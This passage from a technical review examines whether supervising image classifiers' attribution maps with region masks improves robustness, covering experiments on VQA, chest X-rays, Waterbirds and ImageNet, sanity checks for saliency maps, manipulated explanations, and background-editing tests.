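- its attribution map should match the human one.

Only the last of these resembles HINT or a mask penalty. The other three change the input and train the model to respond appropriately, so they act more directly on what the model relies on. Ying and colleagues report that their best version outperforms strong baselines both on test questions that resemble the training questions and on ones that don't. If so, annotated regions can help a VQA model, but this doesn't support the claim that matching a map to them is enough.

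Reich and Schultz (2024) argue in *On the Role of Visual Grounding in VQA* that a correct answer on a VQA test should require both sound reasoning and grounding, meaning that the model relies on the relevant parts of the picture. On a test that enforced this, almost no correct answer would have bad grounding. On VQA-CPv2, UpDn answered 14.2% of the questions correctly with good grounding and 36.2% correctly with bad grounding. About 72% of its correct answers were badly grounded, which is close to what Shrestha's team found with a different measure. The three other benchmarks they examined had the same problem.

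Such a test is a poor way to tell whether grounding helps, because a model can do well on it without grounding. Reich and Schultz therefore built a test where grounding should matter. They took questions whose answer is an object in the picture, such as "cat", and edited the picture's description so that the answer became "dog" or "bird". They didn't change the question's wording, so a model that ignored the edited object would give the old answer.

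UpDn scored 40.1% on the original questions and only 16.3% on the edited ones. Reich and Schultz then trained it on inputs that always contained accurate information about the relevant objects. Its accuracy rose only to 41.7% on the original questions but to 64.4% on the edited ones, and the share of questions with good grounding rose from 27.3% to 66.3%. Accuracy and grounding can improve together when the test requires grounding, but accuracy on ordinary questions may not reflect the improvement at all.

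That training method cleans up the input instead of penalizing a map, as attention supervision does. The models also received written descriptions of objects, converted into numbers, in place of image features. The result shows what a better test can reveal, but it provides little evidence about whether masks would have the same effect.

### Chest X-rays

Viviano and colleagues expected that training an image classifier to ignore everything outside a mask would improve both its predictions on shifted data and its attribution maps. In their synthetic task, where the networks counted crosses and a box revealed the answer, the results roughly matched this expectation. Across all the trained networks, those with a higher AUC also tended to have a higher IoU.

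They then built two tasks from real X-rays. In the site task, the networks had to recognize an enlarged heart in images from two hospital collections. In training, 90% of the patients with the condition came from one collection, and in the test 90% came from the other. The mask was a circle that excluded the edges of the picture, where the two collections visibly differ. In the view task, the networks had to recognize pneumonia, and the shortcut was whether the X-ray beam had entered from the front or the back. The masks were boxes that doctors had drawn around signs of the disease.

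The table covers ten networks trained with each method. It gives the AUC on the test images, with its standard deviation, and the IoU between the mask and the input-gradient map.

| Training | View task, AUC | View task, IoU | Site task, AUC | Site task, IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.20 ± 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.70 ± 0.05 | 0.40 |
| Shuffled backgrounds only | 0.56 ± 0.16 | 0.07 | 0.77 ± 0.09 | 0.38 |
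| ActDiff | 0.68 ± 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.73 ± 0.03 | 0.62 |
| Adversarial | 0.62 ± 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.68 ± 0.07 | 0.36 |
| GradMask | 0.49 ± 0.06 | 0.17 | 0.74 ± 0.03 | 0.57 |
| 2017 loss | 0.21 ± 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.57 ± 0.09 | 0.38 |

(The adversarial method trains a second network to detect from the features whether the background has been shuffled, and trains the classifier to prevent this.)

The ordinary network had an AUC of 0.20 on the view task, far worse than guessing. If the healthy patients mirror the 90/10 split, a classifier that used only the view would have an AUC of 0.10, so 0.20 indicates a heavy dependence on the view. ActDiff raised the AUC to 0.68, not far from the 0.76 that ordinary training reached on data without the shortcut. But the maps' IoU with the boxes fell from 0.10 to 0.08 with input gradients, from 0.05 to 0.02 with integrated gradients and from 0.08 to 0.04 with occlusion.

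GradMask shows the reverse pattern, with the best input-gradient IoU on the view task but an AUC no better than chance. The network may still have learned something about disease, because its AUC was well above 0.20, and an AUC near 0.5 can arise when real evidence of disease and a leftover shortcut push its predictions in opposite directions. But anyone who chose among these networks by their maps would have picked GradMask over ActDiff.

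On the site task, ActDiff and GradMask had better maps and a slightly higher AUC. Training on shuffled backgrounds gave the highest AUC, but its input-gradient maps were no better than those from ordinary training. With balanced data and no shortcut to remove, GradMask raised IoU from 0.48 to 0.55 but AUC only from 0.93 to 0.94.

The IoU values need a baseline of their own. This scoring rule keeps as many top pixels as the mask contains, so if the mask fills a fraction $a$ of the picture, a map that highlights pixels at random has an expected IoU of about

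$$\frac{a^2}{2a - a^2} = \frac{a}{2-a}.$$

This is 0.05 for boxes that fill a tenth of the picture and 0.65 for a circle that touches all four edges. The higher scores on the site task are therefore no evidence of better maps, and even GradMask's 0.17 on the view task is a modest overlap.

### Did the mask cause ActDiff's gain?

A follow-up experiment in the paper's appendix raises a more basic doubt about whether the gains come from looking at the right regions. ActDiff had done badly on data without a shortcut, so Viviano and colleagues searched for its settings again, allowing much smaller penalty weights. On the view task with the shortcut, the selected weight was about $10^{-12}$, and the AUC was 0.71, as good as before.

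A penalty multiplied by a trillionth should have no effect on training. Viviano and colleagues suspect that ActDiff's penalty is unusually strong on this dataset because the boxes are small. But its gradients would have to be about a trillion times as large as the cross-entropy's to have a comparable effect, which is hard to believe.

The learning rate is a more obvious explanation. ActDiff used 0.000017 in this run, while ordinary training used 0.01, nearly 600 times as much. The slower training may have kept the network from learning the shortcut as thoroughly. The search for ordinary training covered the same range of learning rates and still settled on 0.01, which counts against this explanation, but it tried only a limited number of settings and could have missed a good one. Another possibility is that the shuffled copies affect the network even without any penalty, because ActDiff passes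 them through batch normalization layers, which keep running averages of their inputs.

Running ordinary training at ActDiff's learning rate would help to decide between these explanations, but the paper doesn't report such a run. Without it, the jump from 0.20 to 0.68 is weak evidence that masks improve accuracy on this task, though it is still good evidence that accuracy can rise a lot while the maps stay poor.

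The gain also depended on tuning with images in which the shortcut was reversed. When the validation images had the same 90/10 split as the training images and the penalty weight was fixed at 1, ActDiff's test AUC on the view task was 0.33, compared with 0.37 for ordinary training.

Viviano and colleagues used small medical datasets with large shifts between training and test, and they say that other settings need study before anyone can conclude that maps and generalization are unrelated. They also note that a network can learn a feature from inside the mask and then respond to something similar outside it. The masks also do nothing about a misleading feature inside them, which matters on the view task because the direction of the beam changes the appearance of the lungs as well as the shoulders.

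### Accuracy and hit rates on Waterbirds

The comparison is cleaner on Waterbirds because the shortcut is almost entirely outside the mask. Yang measured each network's hit rate, which is how often the peak of its class activation map fell on the bird. Here are the hit rates and worst-group accuracies.

| Method | Waterbirds-95, hit rate | Waterbirds-95, worst group | Waterbirds-100, hit rate | Waterbirds-100, worst group |
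|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 59.9% | 71.2% | 46.5% | 40.3% |
| Class weighting | 67.4% | 70.8% | 59.3% | 32.9% |
| ABN | 7.8% | 62.9% | 6.5% | 34.6% |
| AFR | 63.9% | 90.4% | 61.6% | 38.4% |
| GALS | 69.4% | 76.0% | 59.3% | 57.2% |
| R4RR | 76.6% | 87.1% | 74.7% | 84.8% |

R4RR has the highest hit rate on both versions, and on Waterbirds-100 it also has by far the highest accuracy. In other comparisons, differences in hit rate did not match differences in accuracy. On Waterbirds-95, AFR had higher worst-group accuracy than R4RR, although its maps hit the bird 12.7 points less often. On Waterbirds-100, AFR's hit rate was 15 points above that of ordinary training, but its accuracy was no higher. Class weighting and GALS had the same hit rate there, but their worst-group accuracy differed by 24 points.

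AFR's result on Waterbirds-95 makes sense because reweighting counterexamples can reduce the background's influence on the predicted label without constraining the map. A map's peak can also fall outside the bird even if most of the useful evidence comes from the bird.

The Waterbirds-100 figures suggest that hit rate is not a reliable measure of robustness. AFR and class weighting apparently moved the peak onto the bird in many more images, but their networks still failed when the background changed. AFR starts from a separately trained network, which may account for part of the difference in its hit rate. The thesis reports no spread for the hit rates, so small differences between methods may be noise.

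R4RR's correct maps may still have been necessary. On Waterbirds-100, where AFR has no counterexamples to reweight, only GALS and R4RR showed a clear gain, and they were the two methods that received outside information about where the bird was.

### High overlap with little extra accuracy

The contrast between alignment and accuracy was even larger when Hundal and colleagues compared segmentation masks with CLIP maps on the pet photographs.

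| Network | IoU, masks | IoU, CLIP maps | Accuracy, masks | Accuracy, CLIP maps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 67.1% | 2.5% | 77.8% | 73.1% |
| ConvNeXt | 71.3% | 3.8% | 80.6% | 75.5% |
| EfficientNet | 71.3% | 4.4% | 85.4% | 85.7% |
| ViT | 80.2% | 3.2% | 85.5% | 85.9% |
| Swin V2 | 73.2% | 5.1% | 90.6% | 91.5% |
| MaxViT | 74.0% | 4.8% | 94.1% | 94.3% |

For Swin V2, the masks raised IoU by 68 points, but accuracy was 0.9 points lower. Across all three datasets, accuracy was on average 1.1 points higher with the masks than with CLIP maps. This difference came entirely from ResNet-18 and ConvNeXt. The other four networks were on average just as accurate with CLIP maps.

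Swin V2 could get an IoU of 5.1% even if it classified pets by looking at the animals rather than the background. CAMAL's threshold is high, so a map that highlights only the animal's face gets a very low IoU. Swin V2's IoU was also only 8.9% after ordinary training, so low values are normal for networks not trained to highlight whole objects.

The fragmented CLIP maps probably lowered the score too, since a network that copied a fragment would overlap poorly with the full outline. The training loss could matter as much as the maps. Hundal and colleagues say that earlier methods based on CLIP usually just suppress attention outside the reference region. If their baseline does the same, nothing in its training rewards a map for filling the object, whereas CAMAL trains its maps to cover the mask, which is also what the score measures. A pointing-game score for both sets of networks would show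 how often the baseline's maps peaked outside the animal.

The comparison also works as a rough control. Training with the poor CLIP maps raised average accuracy by 1.9 points over ordinary training, while CAMAL raised it by 3.1. Much of both gains comes from two ViT runs in which ordinary training was very unstable. Without those runs, the gains are 1.0 points with the CLIP maps and 2.5 with CAMAL. So between two fifths and three fifths of CAMAL's gain appeared even with maps that overlap the object badly.

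That fits the idea that an added map loss makes training more stable regardless of which regions the map highlights. It doesn't prove this, because the two comparisons used separate sets of runs, and even a fragmented CLIP map contains some information about the object. These datasets also have no planted shortcut, so there was little for correct regions to fix.

### What a full control would need

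A brief search turned up no experiment that trains an image classifier with attention supervision on correct, random and inverted masks and compares the results on a shortcut benchmark. Some studies include parts of this comparison.

*Where Not to Learn* (2026) uses the same foreground masks for its control networks as for its own method, but only to alter the controls' training images. One control sometimes replaces the background with a plain average colour. The other pastes in the background of another training image, which breaks the link between background and label. Neither has an attribution loss, so they test whether penalising the attribution map adds anything once a developer has correct masks. They don't test whether the masks have to be correct, which random masks would test.

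*Teaching with Commentaries* (2020) does compare learned masks with masks of the same size in random positions and with masks taken from other images. The learned masks come from a network trained to produce them for small photographs of animals and vehicles. The results suggest that they pick out more informative regions. But it is not surprising that position matters here, because these masks hide parts of the picture, whereas a penalty leaves all of it visible.

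The most relevant evidence comes from experiments on Waterbirds-100 in which Rao and colleagues switched the task from naming the bird to naming the background. Boxes around the birds raised accuracy on waterbirds on land from 43.4% to as much as 56.1%. When everything outside the boxes was marked as relevant instead, worst-group accuracy at naming the background reached 62.8%, so this network labelled at most 37.2% of waterbirds on land as waterbirds.

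With the same images and labels, the two kinds of mask moved accuracy in opposite directions. A general regularizing effect would have moved it the same way both times, as irrelevant cues did in VQA. This is good evidence that the location of the mask matters on Waterbirds-100. However, the comparison used only four runs per setting and no random masks, and the gain from correct boxes was 12.7 points, much less than R4RR's 44.5.

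Nobody knows how much of R4RR's larger gain depends on correct regions. Corrupting 15% of the maps was too mild a test to show this. Yang also searched penalty weights only from 1 upward, so no trial tested the new optimizer and lower learning rate without maps.

The missing runs would be simple to add. One would keep R4RR's schedule but set the penalty weight to zero. Another would give each image a different image's map, which preserves the typical size and shape of the maps. This second control would be weak on Waterbirds, because most of the birds are near the centre and a borrowed map would often overlap the correct one. Inverting every map would be a clearer test. If correct regions cause the gain, inverted maps should push worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds-100 below that of ordinary training.

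## Can a map look right while the model relies on something else?

Mask training rewards a network when its map falls on the object. The network can earn that reward by relying on the object, or by continuing to use the background in a way the map doesn't measure.

### A background signal with almost no gradient

Suppose a classifier computes the score

$$S = 0.5\,x_o + \tanh(10b)$$

and predicts "waterbird" when $S$ is positive. Here $x_o$ is $+1$ for a waterbird and $-1$ for a landbird, and $b$ is $+1$ for water and $-1$ for land. The function tanh climbs steeply from $-1$ to $1$ around zero and is almost flat everywhere else.

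The gradient is 0.5 for the bird and $10\,(1-\tanh^2(10b))$ for the background, which is about 0.00000008 at either value of $b$, so a gradient map would put almost all of its weight on the bird. But replacing the bird with one of the other type moves the score by 1, while flipping the background moves it by 2. A waterbird on land gets $0.5 - 1 = -0.5$, so the classifier labels it a landbird. The classifier gets every image with a mismatched background wrong, even though the gradient map for each is nearly perfect.

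A gradient penalty wouldn't help. The 2017 loss squares this gradient, which gives less than $10^{-14}$, so even with a weight of 1,000 the penalty would be too small to affect training.

The penalty can even make a strong shortcut stronger. If we replace the 10 with an adjustable number $k$, the background's gradient at $b=\pm1$ has size $k\,(1-\tanh^2 k)$. This is zero at $k=0$, peaks at about $k=0.77$ and then falls back towards zero. A penalty on this gradient therefore lowers $k$ if it starts below 0.77, but *raises* it, strengthening the shortcut, if it starts above.

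This is an extreme case. Real backgrounds vary, and a murky marsh with $b$ close to 0 would give a gradient of about 10, so a few ambiguous training images would make the penalty large. On Decoy MNIST, the 2017 loss restored normal test accuracy, which it couldn't have done by only flattening the network's response to the patches. The X-ray tags that Zhang's team studied may be a milder real example, since they could fade from the input gradients and still show up in later layers.

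Integrated gradients would show that this particular classifier relies on the background. For a waterbird on water, with a baseline of zero for both inputs, they assign a credit of about 1 to the background and 0.5 to the bird.

### Water in the bird's cells

Maps from a late layer have a different blind spot, because each cell already combines information from a wide area of the image.

Suppose the early layers carry the background signal into the cell over the bird, and the last layer computes the two class scores from that cell alone:

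$$S_{\text{waterbird}} = 4 + x_o + 2x_b, \qquad S_{\text{landbird}} = 4 - x_o - 2x_b.$$

All other cells contribute zero. The 4 appears in both scores, so it doesn't affect the prediction, but it keeps the map positive. The whole map lies on the bird for every image and either class, so 100% of it is inside the mask, and no loss that compares this map with the mask can raise that share. Yet the background has twice the bird's weight and determines every prediction.

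Actual networks do at least part of this, which is why masking DINOv2's features late in the network gave no clear benefit.

Mask training may not produce a network like the one in this example. To carry the water signal into the bird's cells, the network has to locate the bird, and a pretrained network already has bird features it can use. R4RR's networks could not reach their high worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds-100 if they worked this way. But a weaker dependence of the same kind could still be present in a network with a good map and good accuracy.

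### Maps that barely depend on the model

Some methods produce maps that depend little on the network. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) introduced two tests for this. The first replaces a trained network's weights with random numbers, either one layer at a time or cumulatively from the output layer down. This destroys what the network has learned, so a map that explains its decisions ought to change. The second trains a network on shuffled labels until it has memorized more than 95% of them. Its accuracy on new images is then no better than guessing, and its maps should differ from those of a network trained on the real labels.

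They ran the tests on an ImageNet network and on small networks for digits and clothing.

| Map | Random weights | Shuffled labels | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input gradients | changes | changes substantially | pass |
| Grad-CAM | changes | changes, becomes more disconnected | pass |
| Integrated gradients, gradient × input | signs scrambled, object still visible | signs change, object still visible | mixed |
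| Guided Backprop | almost no change | still highlights most of the digit | fail |
| Guided Grad-CAM | almost no change | – | fail |

(Guided Backprop is a gradient map that discards negative values on the way back through the network. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies it by Grad-CAM.)

The results are mixed because both methods multiply a gradient by the pixel values. A white digit on a black background therefore appears in the map even if the gradients are random. If the heatmap leaves out the signs, as many do, it looks much the same as before.

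The verdict also depends on how one measures change. On structural similarity, which is meant to measure how alike two pictures look, Grad-CAM's maps for the ImageNet network stayed about as similar to the originals as the maps from the two methods that failed.

Adebayo and colleagues compared several of these maps with the output of an edge detector, an image filter that involves no classifier, and the two looked strikingly similar. An edge detector run on a photo of a gull against a clear sky would highlight the gull and could get a good alignment score, even though there is no prediction to explain.

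Later work has mostly confirmed the pattern and extended it to other methods. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) found that maps from layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the score backwards and divides it among each layer's inputs, still showed the outline of a bird after several blocks of the network were given random weights. A modified version of LRP removed much of the outline. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that the maps changed when the weights were randomized for every method that left the backward gradients unmodified.

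Attention supervision mostly uses input gradients, class activation maps and Grad-CAM, and the checks don't rule these out. The checks can reject a method, but passing them doesn't show that a map is correct. The tanh classifier's gradient map would pass the weight test, because random weights would change it, but it is still wrong about the background. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) ran this test on a new type of transformer and found that the maps changed a lot, but went too far in taking this as a sign that the highlighted regions are what the model uses.

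### Training a network to show a different map

The examples with tanh and the bird's cells are constructed by hand. Heo, Joo and Moon (2019), in *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation*, showed that ordinary training can separate a network's map from its evidence. They fine-tuned ImageNet networks on the usual cross-entropy plus a penalty, which in one version was

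$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{d}\,\lVert h_i - m\rVert_2^2,$$

where $h_i$ is the map for image $i$, $d$ is its number of cells and $m$ is a fixed mask. This has the same form as attention supervision, except that the mask marks the frame of the picture, where there is usually nothing of interest.

With Grad-CAM and a ResNet-50, 97.3% of the maps on 10,000 validation images matched the frame closely enough to count as altered by the researchers' own threshold. Top-1 accuracy fell only from 76.1% to 74.2%. The researchers also trained the network on composite pictures of elephants and fire trucks to swap the two maps, so that the map for "elephant" highlighted the truck. On a ResNet-50, this worked for 76% of the elephant maps and 87.5% of the truck maps, and accuracy was 75.9%. The swap hardly ever worked on a DenseNet-121.

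The network might really have started to use the frame. To check for this kind of change, Heo and colleagues took a DenseNet-121 whose Grad-CAM maps they had trained to drop the original hot spots. They disturbed parts of the images in the order given by a map and recorded how much the prediction worsened. When the order came from the original network's map, the original and altered networks responded almost identically. When it came from the altered map, the prediction worsened less than with a random order. So this network still relied on roughly the same regions as before, and only its map had changed. They report this test for only one network and one kind of alteration, so it is less certain that the result holds for the others.

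The result doesn't apply directly to training with a bird mask. The frame contains little evidence about the label, so a network could satisfy both losses only by producing a map that doesn't show the evidence it uses. If the mask covers the bird, a network can satisfy both by using the bird. The experiment does show that a network can reach a low map penalty and good accuracy without changing what it relies on.

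Anders, Pasliev and colleagues (2020) show in *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* that for any classifier, one can construct another with the same training, validation and test errors but arbitrarily different maps. Suppose, for example, that two pixels $p$ and $q$ have the same value in every available image. Adding $c\,(p-q)$ to the score changes no prediction, because the term is always zero, but it adds $c$ to the gradient at $p$ and $-c$ at $q$. If $c$ is large, these two pixels dominate the map. The gradient describes what would happen if $p$ changed without $q$, which never happens in the data.

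### Altered pictures, and some defences

It is also possible to leave the network alone and change the picture. Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, took an image $x$ and searched for a barely visible change that would turn its map $h$ into a target map $h^t$ from a different image, while the network's output $g$ stayed the same. They minimized

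$$\lVert h(x_{\text{adv}}) - h^t\rVert^2 + \gamma\,\lVert g(x_{\text{adv}}) - g(x)\rVert^2$$

over the altered image $x_{\text{adv}}$, with $\gamma$ setting the balance between the two goals. In one case, they gave a picture of a dog the map of a cat. They tested six kinds of map, including input gradients and integrated gradients, on 100 images each with a VGG-16. Every classification stayed the same, and the median change in the output was around 0.001.

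Dombrowski and colleagues trace this to the shape of the network's function. The gradient is perpendicular to the surface on which the output is constant, so if that surface bends sharply, a small step along it can change the gradient's direction a lot without changing the output. As a defence, they reduce this bending by computing the map on a copy of the network in which a smooth curve replaces the sharp corner of each ReLU, leaving the classifier itself unchanged. This recovered the original maps from the altered images, and the smoothed maps were considerably harder to attack directly.

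Smoothing also helps against altered networks. SmoothGrad averages gradient maps over many noisy copies of an image. Heo and colleagues had to give up about 10 points of top-5 accuracy to alter a VGG-19's SmoothGrad maps convincingly, compared with about one point for the other maps. Adding noise to the network's weights didn't reveal the alteration. Anders and colleagues propose changes to existing map methods and report that these make the methods much more robust.

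*Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a review of how explanations relate to fairness, still lists deliberate manipulation among the field's most significant findings. It cites work showing that an unfair model can pass an audit that relies on after-the-fact explanations.

Developers who use attention supervision usually don't intend to deceive anyone, but training optimizes the loss, which rewards a good map whatever the developers intend.

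### Scoring a network on the map it trained with

Yang both trains and scores R4RR on class activation maps. The test images are new, so the high hit rate shows that the improvement in the maps generalizes. It can't show that the model now relies on the bird, because a network that encoded information about the water in the cells covering the bird would get the same score.

The comparison with other methods is also uneven. AFR and class weighting don't train any map towards the bird. GALS usually penalizes input gradients, but the pointing game uses a different kind of map. R4RR's lead in hit rate therefore partly reflects the choice of map.

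Hundal and colleagues' evaluation of CAMAL has the same problem. The IoU of 80.2% for a vision transformer on pets largely measures how well training achieved its own objective. But they also run tests that remove and restore pixels, which most papers in this literature don't do.

One partial remedy is to score the network with a kind of map that wasn't used in training. Experiments by Heo and colleagues show how much this can reveal. They trained each network to move the highlighted area in one kind of map to the frame of the image, then checked three kinds of map, all taken from a late layer. The table gives the percentage of maps that counted as altered.

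| Network | Map used in training | Grad-CAM | LRP | Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | Grad-CAM | 89.2 | 5.8 | 0.0 |
| VGG-19 | LRP | 0.8 | 87.5 | 66.8 |
| ResNet-50 | Grad-CAM | 97.3 | 0.8 | 0.0 |
| ResNet-50 | LRP | 42.1 | 83.2 | 81.1 |
| DenseNet-121 | Grad-CAM | 81.8 | 0.4 | 92.1 |
| DenseNet-121 | LRP | 35.7 | 26.6 | 88.2 |

Checking the Grad-CAM-trained ResNet-50 with LRP would have shown that something was wrong, since fewer than 1% of the LRP maps had moved to the frame. But checking the DenseNet-121 with gradients would have appeared to confirm the false map. A second map that disagrees with the first is a clear warning, but agreement is less reassuring when the two methods are similar. Grad-CAM and input gradients both measure tiny changes, so they can miss the same problem.

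For R4RR, such a check would need no new training. Yang's thesis already includes RISE maps for a handful of images in its comparison pictures, but reports no hit rate for them. RISE hides large parts of the image, so it would detect the background's influence in both constructed examples. A pointing game with RISE maps over the whole test set would be much better evidence than the existing pointing game.

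Another option is to train on a map that is harder to manipulate. Hundal and colleagues mention that their method could also use DiffGradCAM (2025), a Grad-CAM variant designed to resist adversarial training, but their experiments use ordinary Grad-CAM.

### A few heatmaps as evidence

Many papers support their claims with a figure of selected heatmaps. Park and colleagues do this for SCER, the method meant to reduce the background's influence on a network's features. Their figure compares Grad-CAM maps for three networks on Waterbirds images. The ordinary network's maps spread over the background, the Group DRO network's maps cover part of the bird, and the SCER network's maps cover the head, body, wings and tail. Park and colleagues conclude that SCER makes the network use bird features and suppresses the background.

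In one respect, this is better evidence than R4RR's hit rate: the comparison isn't circular, because SCER's loss acts on features and never on a map. The figure shows that the three networks can produce visibly different maps for the same image, and that SCER's map can cover a whole bird.

A figure with a few example maps can't establish how often one network's map lands on the bird while the other's misses it. Yang's hit rates on Waterbirds-95 are 59.9% for ordinary training and 76.6% for R4RR. If hits and misses were independent between the two networks, R4RR's map would be on the bird and the ordinary network's off it in about 1,780 of the 5,794 test images, and the opposite would be true in about 810. There would be enough examples of each kind to make a figure that favours either network.

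Choosing the images at random would remove this freedom, but a handful would still be weak evidence. Four random images would all be hits 34% of the time at R4RR's rate and 13% of the time at the ordinary network's rate, so four hits are less than three times as likely with R4RR.

Such figures also make a map seem better the more of the object it covers. Park and colleagues criticize Group DRO because its maps leave out parts of the bird, but part of a bird may be enough to classify it. Their accuracy results are more informative than the maps. On Waterbirds, SCER reached 91.2% accuracy in the worst group, compared with 78.6% for Group DRO.

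Adebayo and colleagues also warn of confirmation bias. Someone who knows that the picture shows a bird will readily accept highlighted feathers as the reason for the label. A map that highlights the lake instead at least suggests a specific experiment, which is to replace the lake and see whether the model's answer changes.

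## What does changing the image reveal about the model's evidence?

Researchers can also use a region mask to test which pixels a classifier relies on. The mask separates the bird's pixels from the lake's, so a researcher can change one set, keep the other and record the effect on the classifier's output.

Three versions of the two-feature classifier put weights of 3 and 0, 0 and 3, or 2 and 1 on the bird and the background. All three give a pelican on a lake a 95% probability of being a waterbird. The table gives the probability of "waterbird" after each edit, assuming that removing the bird or the background sets its feature to zero and that adding noise halves it.

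| Edit | Relies on the bird (3, 0) | Relies on the background (0, 3) | Relies on both (2, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace the water with land | 95% | 5% | 73% |
| Remove the bird | 50% | 95% | 73% |
| Add noise to the bird | 82% | 95% | 88% |
| Add noise to the background | 95% | 82% | 92% |
| Delete whichever part matters most | 50% | 50% | 73% |

The first four edits distinguish the three classifiers only if the researcher records probabilities, because the third classifier's predicted label never changes. Its probability for "waterbird" drops to 73% both when the background is swapped and when the bird is removed. These equal drops don't mean that the bird and background matter equally, because swapping the background replaces evidence for "waterbird" with evidence against it, while removing the bird only takes evidence away.

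A single edit can also miss a dependence completely. Suppose a classifier predicts "waterbird" if an image contains either a waterbird or water. For the pelican on the lake, the prediction stays the same if we remove only the pelican or replace only the lake. A sparrow over the same lake would reveal the shortcut, because the classifier would predict "waterbird" and then change its prediction when we replaced the water. The test therefore has to include images in which the object and background are associated with different labels.

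### Swapping backgrounds on ImageNet

Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020), in *Noise or Signal*, ran such tests on ImageNet photographs, which they grouped into nine broad classes such as dog, bird, vehicle and fish. They cut out the objects with a segmentation algorithm and pasted them onto backgrounds from other photographs. In one test set the new background came from the same class as the object, and in another it came from a random class. In a third set, they hid the object by covering its bounding box with strips of the surrounding background. The table shows the accuracy of two ResNet-50s, one trained on all of ImageNet and one trained only on the nine classes.

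| Training images | Original photographs | Background from the same class | Background from a random class | Background only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of ImageNet | 96.2% | 82.3% | 76.3% | 17.8% |
| Nine classes | 96.3% | 89.9% | 75.6% | 43.6% |

Cutting and pasting an object lowers accuracy even when the new background suits it. Xiao and colleagues therefore measure reliance on the background as the difference in accuracy between the two pasted sets, which have the same rough edges. By this measure, the background accounts for 6.0 points in the first network and 14.3 in the second. Comparing only the original photographs with the random backgrounds would hide this gap, since the networks lost 19.9 and 20.7 points. Xiao and colleagues could not explain why training on all of ImageNet helped so much. Finer classes and more images each made only a small difference.

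The paper also reports that, for 87.5% of the objects, at least one background made the network name the background's class instead of the object's. This is less alarming than it sounds because it is a worst case over a large collection of backgrounds. With 1,000 backgrounds to try and independent outcomes, an error rate of about 0.2% per background would be enough to produce that figure.

They also estimate that a network trained on a smaller set of images needs the background to classify about 35% of photographs correctly. It classified these photographs correctly with their original backgrounds and incorrectly with randomly chosen ones. But its accuracy also fell by 12 points when the new background came from the right class, so the pasting itself probably caused some of these errors.

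### Noise in one region

In *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity*, Moayeri, Pope and colleagues (2022) added random noise to either the object or the background. They collected outlines for about 26,000 ImageNet photographs in ten classes. For each test image they tried seven noise levels, with ten random draws per level and region.

Networks differ in how well they cope with noise in general, so the raw drop in accuracy isn't a fair comparison. Let $a_{\text{obj}}$ be the accuracy with noise on the object, $a_{\text{bg}}$ the accuracy with noise on the background, and $\bar a$ their average. The score, relative foreground sensitivity, is

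$$\mathrm{RFS} = \frac{a_{\text{bg}} - a_{\text{obj}}}{2\min(\bar a,\, 1-\bar a)}.$$

The denominator is the largest gap possible with that average. A network with 90% accuracy under background noise and 70% under object noise scores 0.5, while one with 60% and 40% scores 0.2, although the gap is 20 points in both cases. A negative score means noise on the background reduced accuracy more than noise on the object did.

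All the networks reached at least 90% accuracy on the clean test images, yet their scores varied widely. Most were more sensitive to noise on the object than on the background, but for many photographs of ships and birds, noise on the background did more harm. Adversarial training, which prepares a network for tiny malicious changes to its input, made ResNets rely relatively more on the background. Xiao and colleagues had also found that it didn't reduce the background gap they measured. Contrastive training, which includes the method behind CLIP, lowered the score too. Moayeri and colleagues report that attribution maps alone did not reveal these trends.

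Adding noise to the background changes it less than replacing it does. A noisy lake is still recognizable, and its average colour hardly changes, so a network that identified water by its blue colour could pass the test. Noise can also lower accuracy just because the network has never seen a speckled background. The score is therefore better for comparing networks than for showing that a particular network ignores the background.

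### Do newer models still depend on the background?

In *How Far Is Too Far?*, Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026) varied how badly the background fits the object. They removed the objects from 1,137 ImageNet photographs, filled the holes with an image generator under human supervision, and pasted in objects from other classes. To measure how far apart two classes are, they compared the weights that ten trained classifiers assign to each class in their last layer. Classes with similar weights, such as two kinds of bird, count as close.

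In all 35 models tested, including convolutional networks, vision transformers and CLIP, accuracy fell as the object's class became less related to the background's. It was 9 to 19 points lower for the most distant pairs than for the closest. CLIP's training on captions did not prevent the decline. The decline persisted with controls for the object's position and size and for visible seams around it.

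Six representative models still identified the object in 13.3% of images on average after it was removed, compared with 0.1% for random guessing among 1,000 classes. About a quarter of their wrong answers were among the 25 classes closest to the right one.

The result depends on how distance is defined. Measuring it with a dictionary-like hierarchy of words, or with CLIP's text network, gave differently shaped curves. Natural scenery usually made unrelated objects harder to classify, but in some scenes, more often human-made ones, accuracy *rose* with distance. A mismatched background doesn't always mislead a model, so a test with only a few backgrounds could give the wrong impression.

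Bersch and colleagues also looked inside one vision transformer. In some of its errors, many patches still carried evidence for the right object, but the token used for the final decision did not reflect it. They raised accuracy by up to 5.7 points by using the patch evidence to re-rank the answers, though they measured this on the same images they used to develop the procedure. As with the ordinary Waterbirds networks, at least part of the problem seems to be how the network weighs its evidence.

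### Deleting pixels in the order of a map

The remaining edit tests an attribution map. A program deletes pixels from the image, starting with those the map scores as most important, and records the network's confidence after each step. In the reverse version, it starts from an empty image and inserts the most important pixels first. If the map is faithful, confidence should fall quickly during deletion and rise quickly during insertion. Results are usually summarized by the area under the confidence curve, which should be small for deletion and large for insertion.

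Hundal and colleagues ran both the removal and insertion tests on their networks for pets, flowers and breast ultrasounds, setting deleted pixels to zero. Networks trained with CAMAL on segmentation masks had a 39% smaller area under the removal curve and a 35.3% larger area under the insertion curve than networks trained on CLIP-derived maps.

CAMAL's advantage over ordinary training was much smaller, at 13.6% for removal and 6.4% for insertion. Together, the two comparisons, which used separate runs, suggest that ordinary networks did nearly 30% better than the ones trained on CLIP maps on both tests. Most of CAMAL's advantage over the CLIP-trained networks therefore seems to come from how poorly those networks' maps ranked the pixels. Training on bad reference maps may have made the networks' own maps less faithful than they would have been without map supervision.

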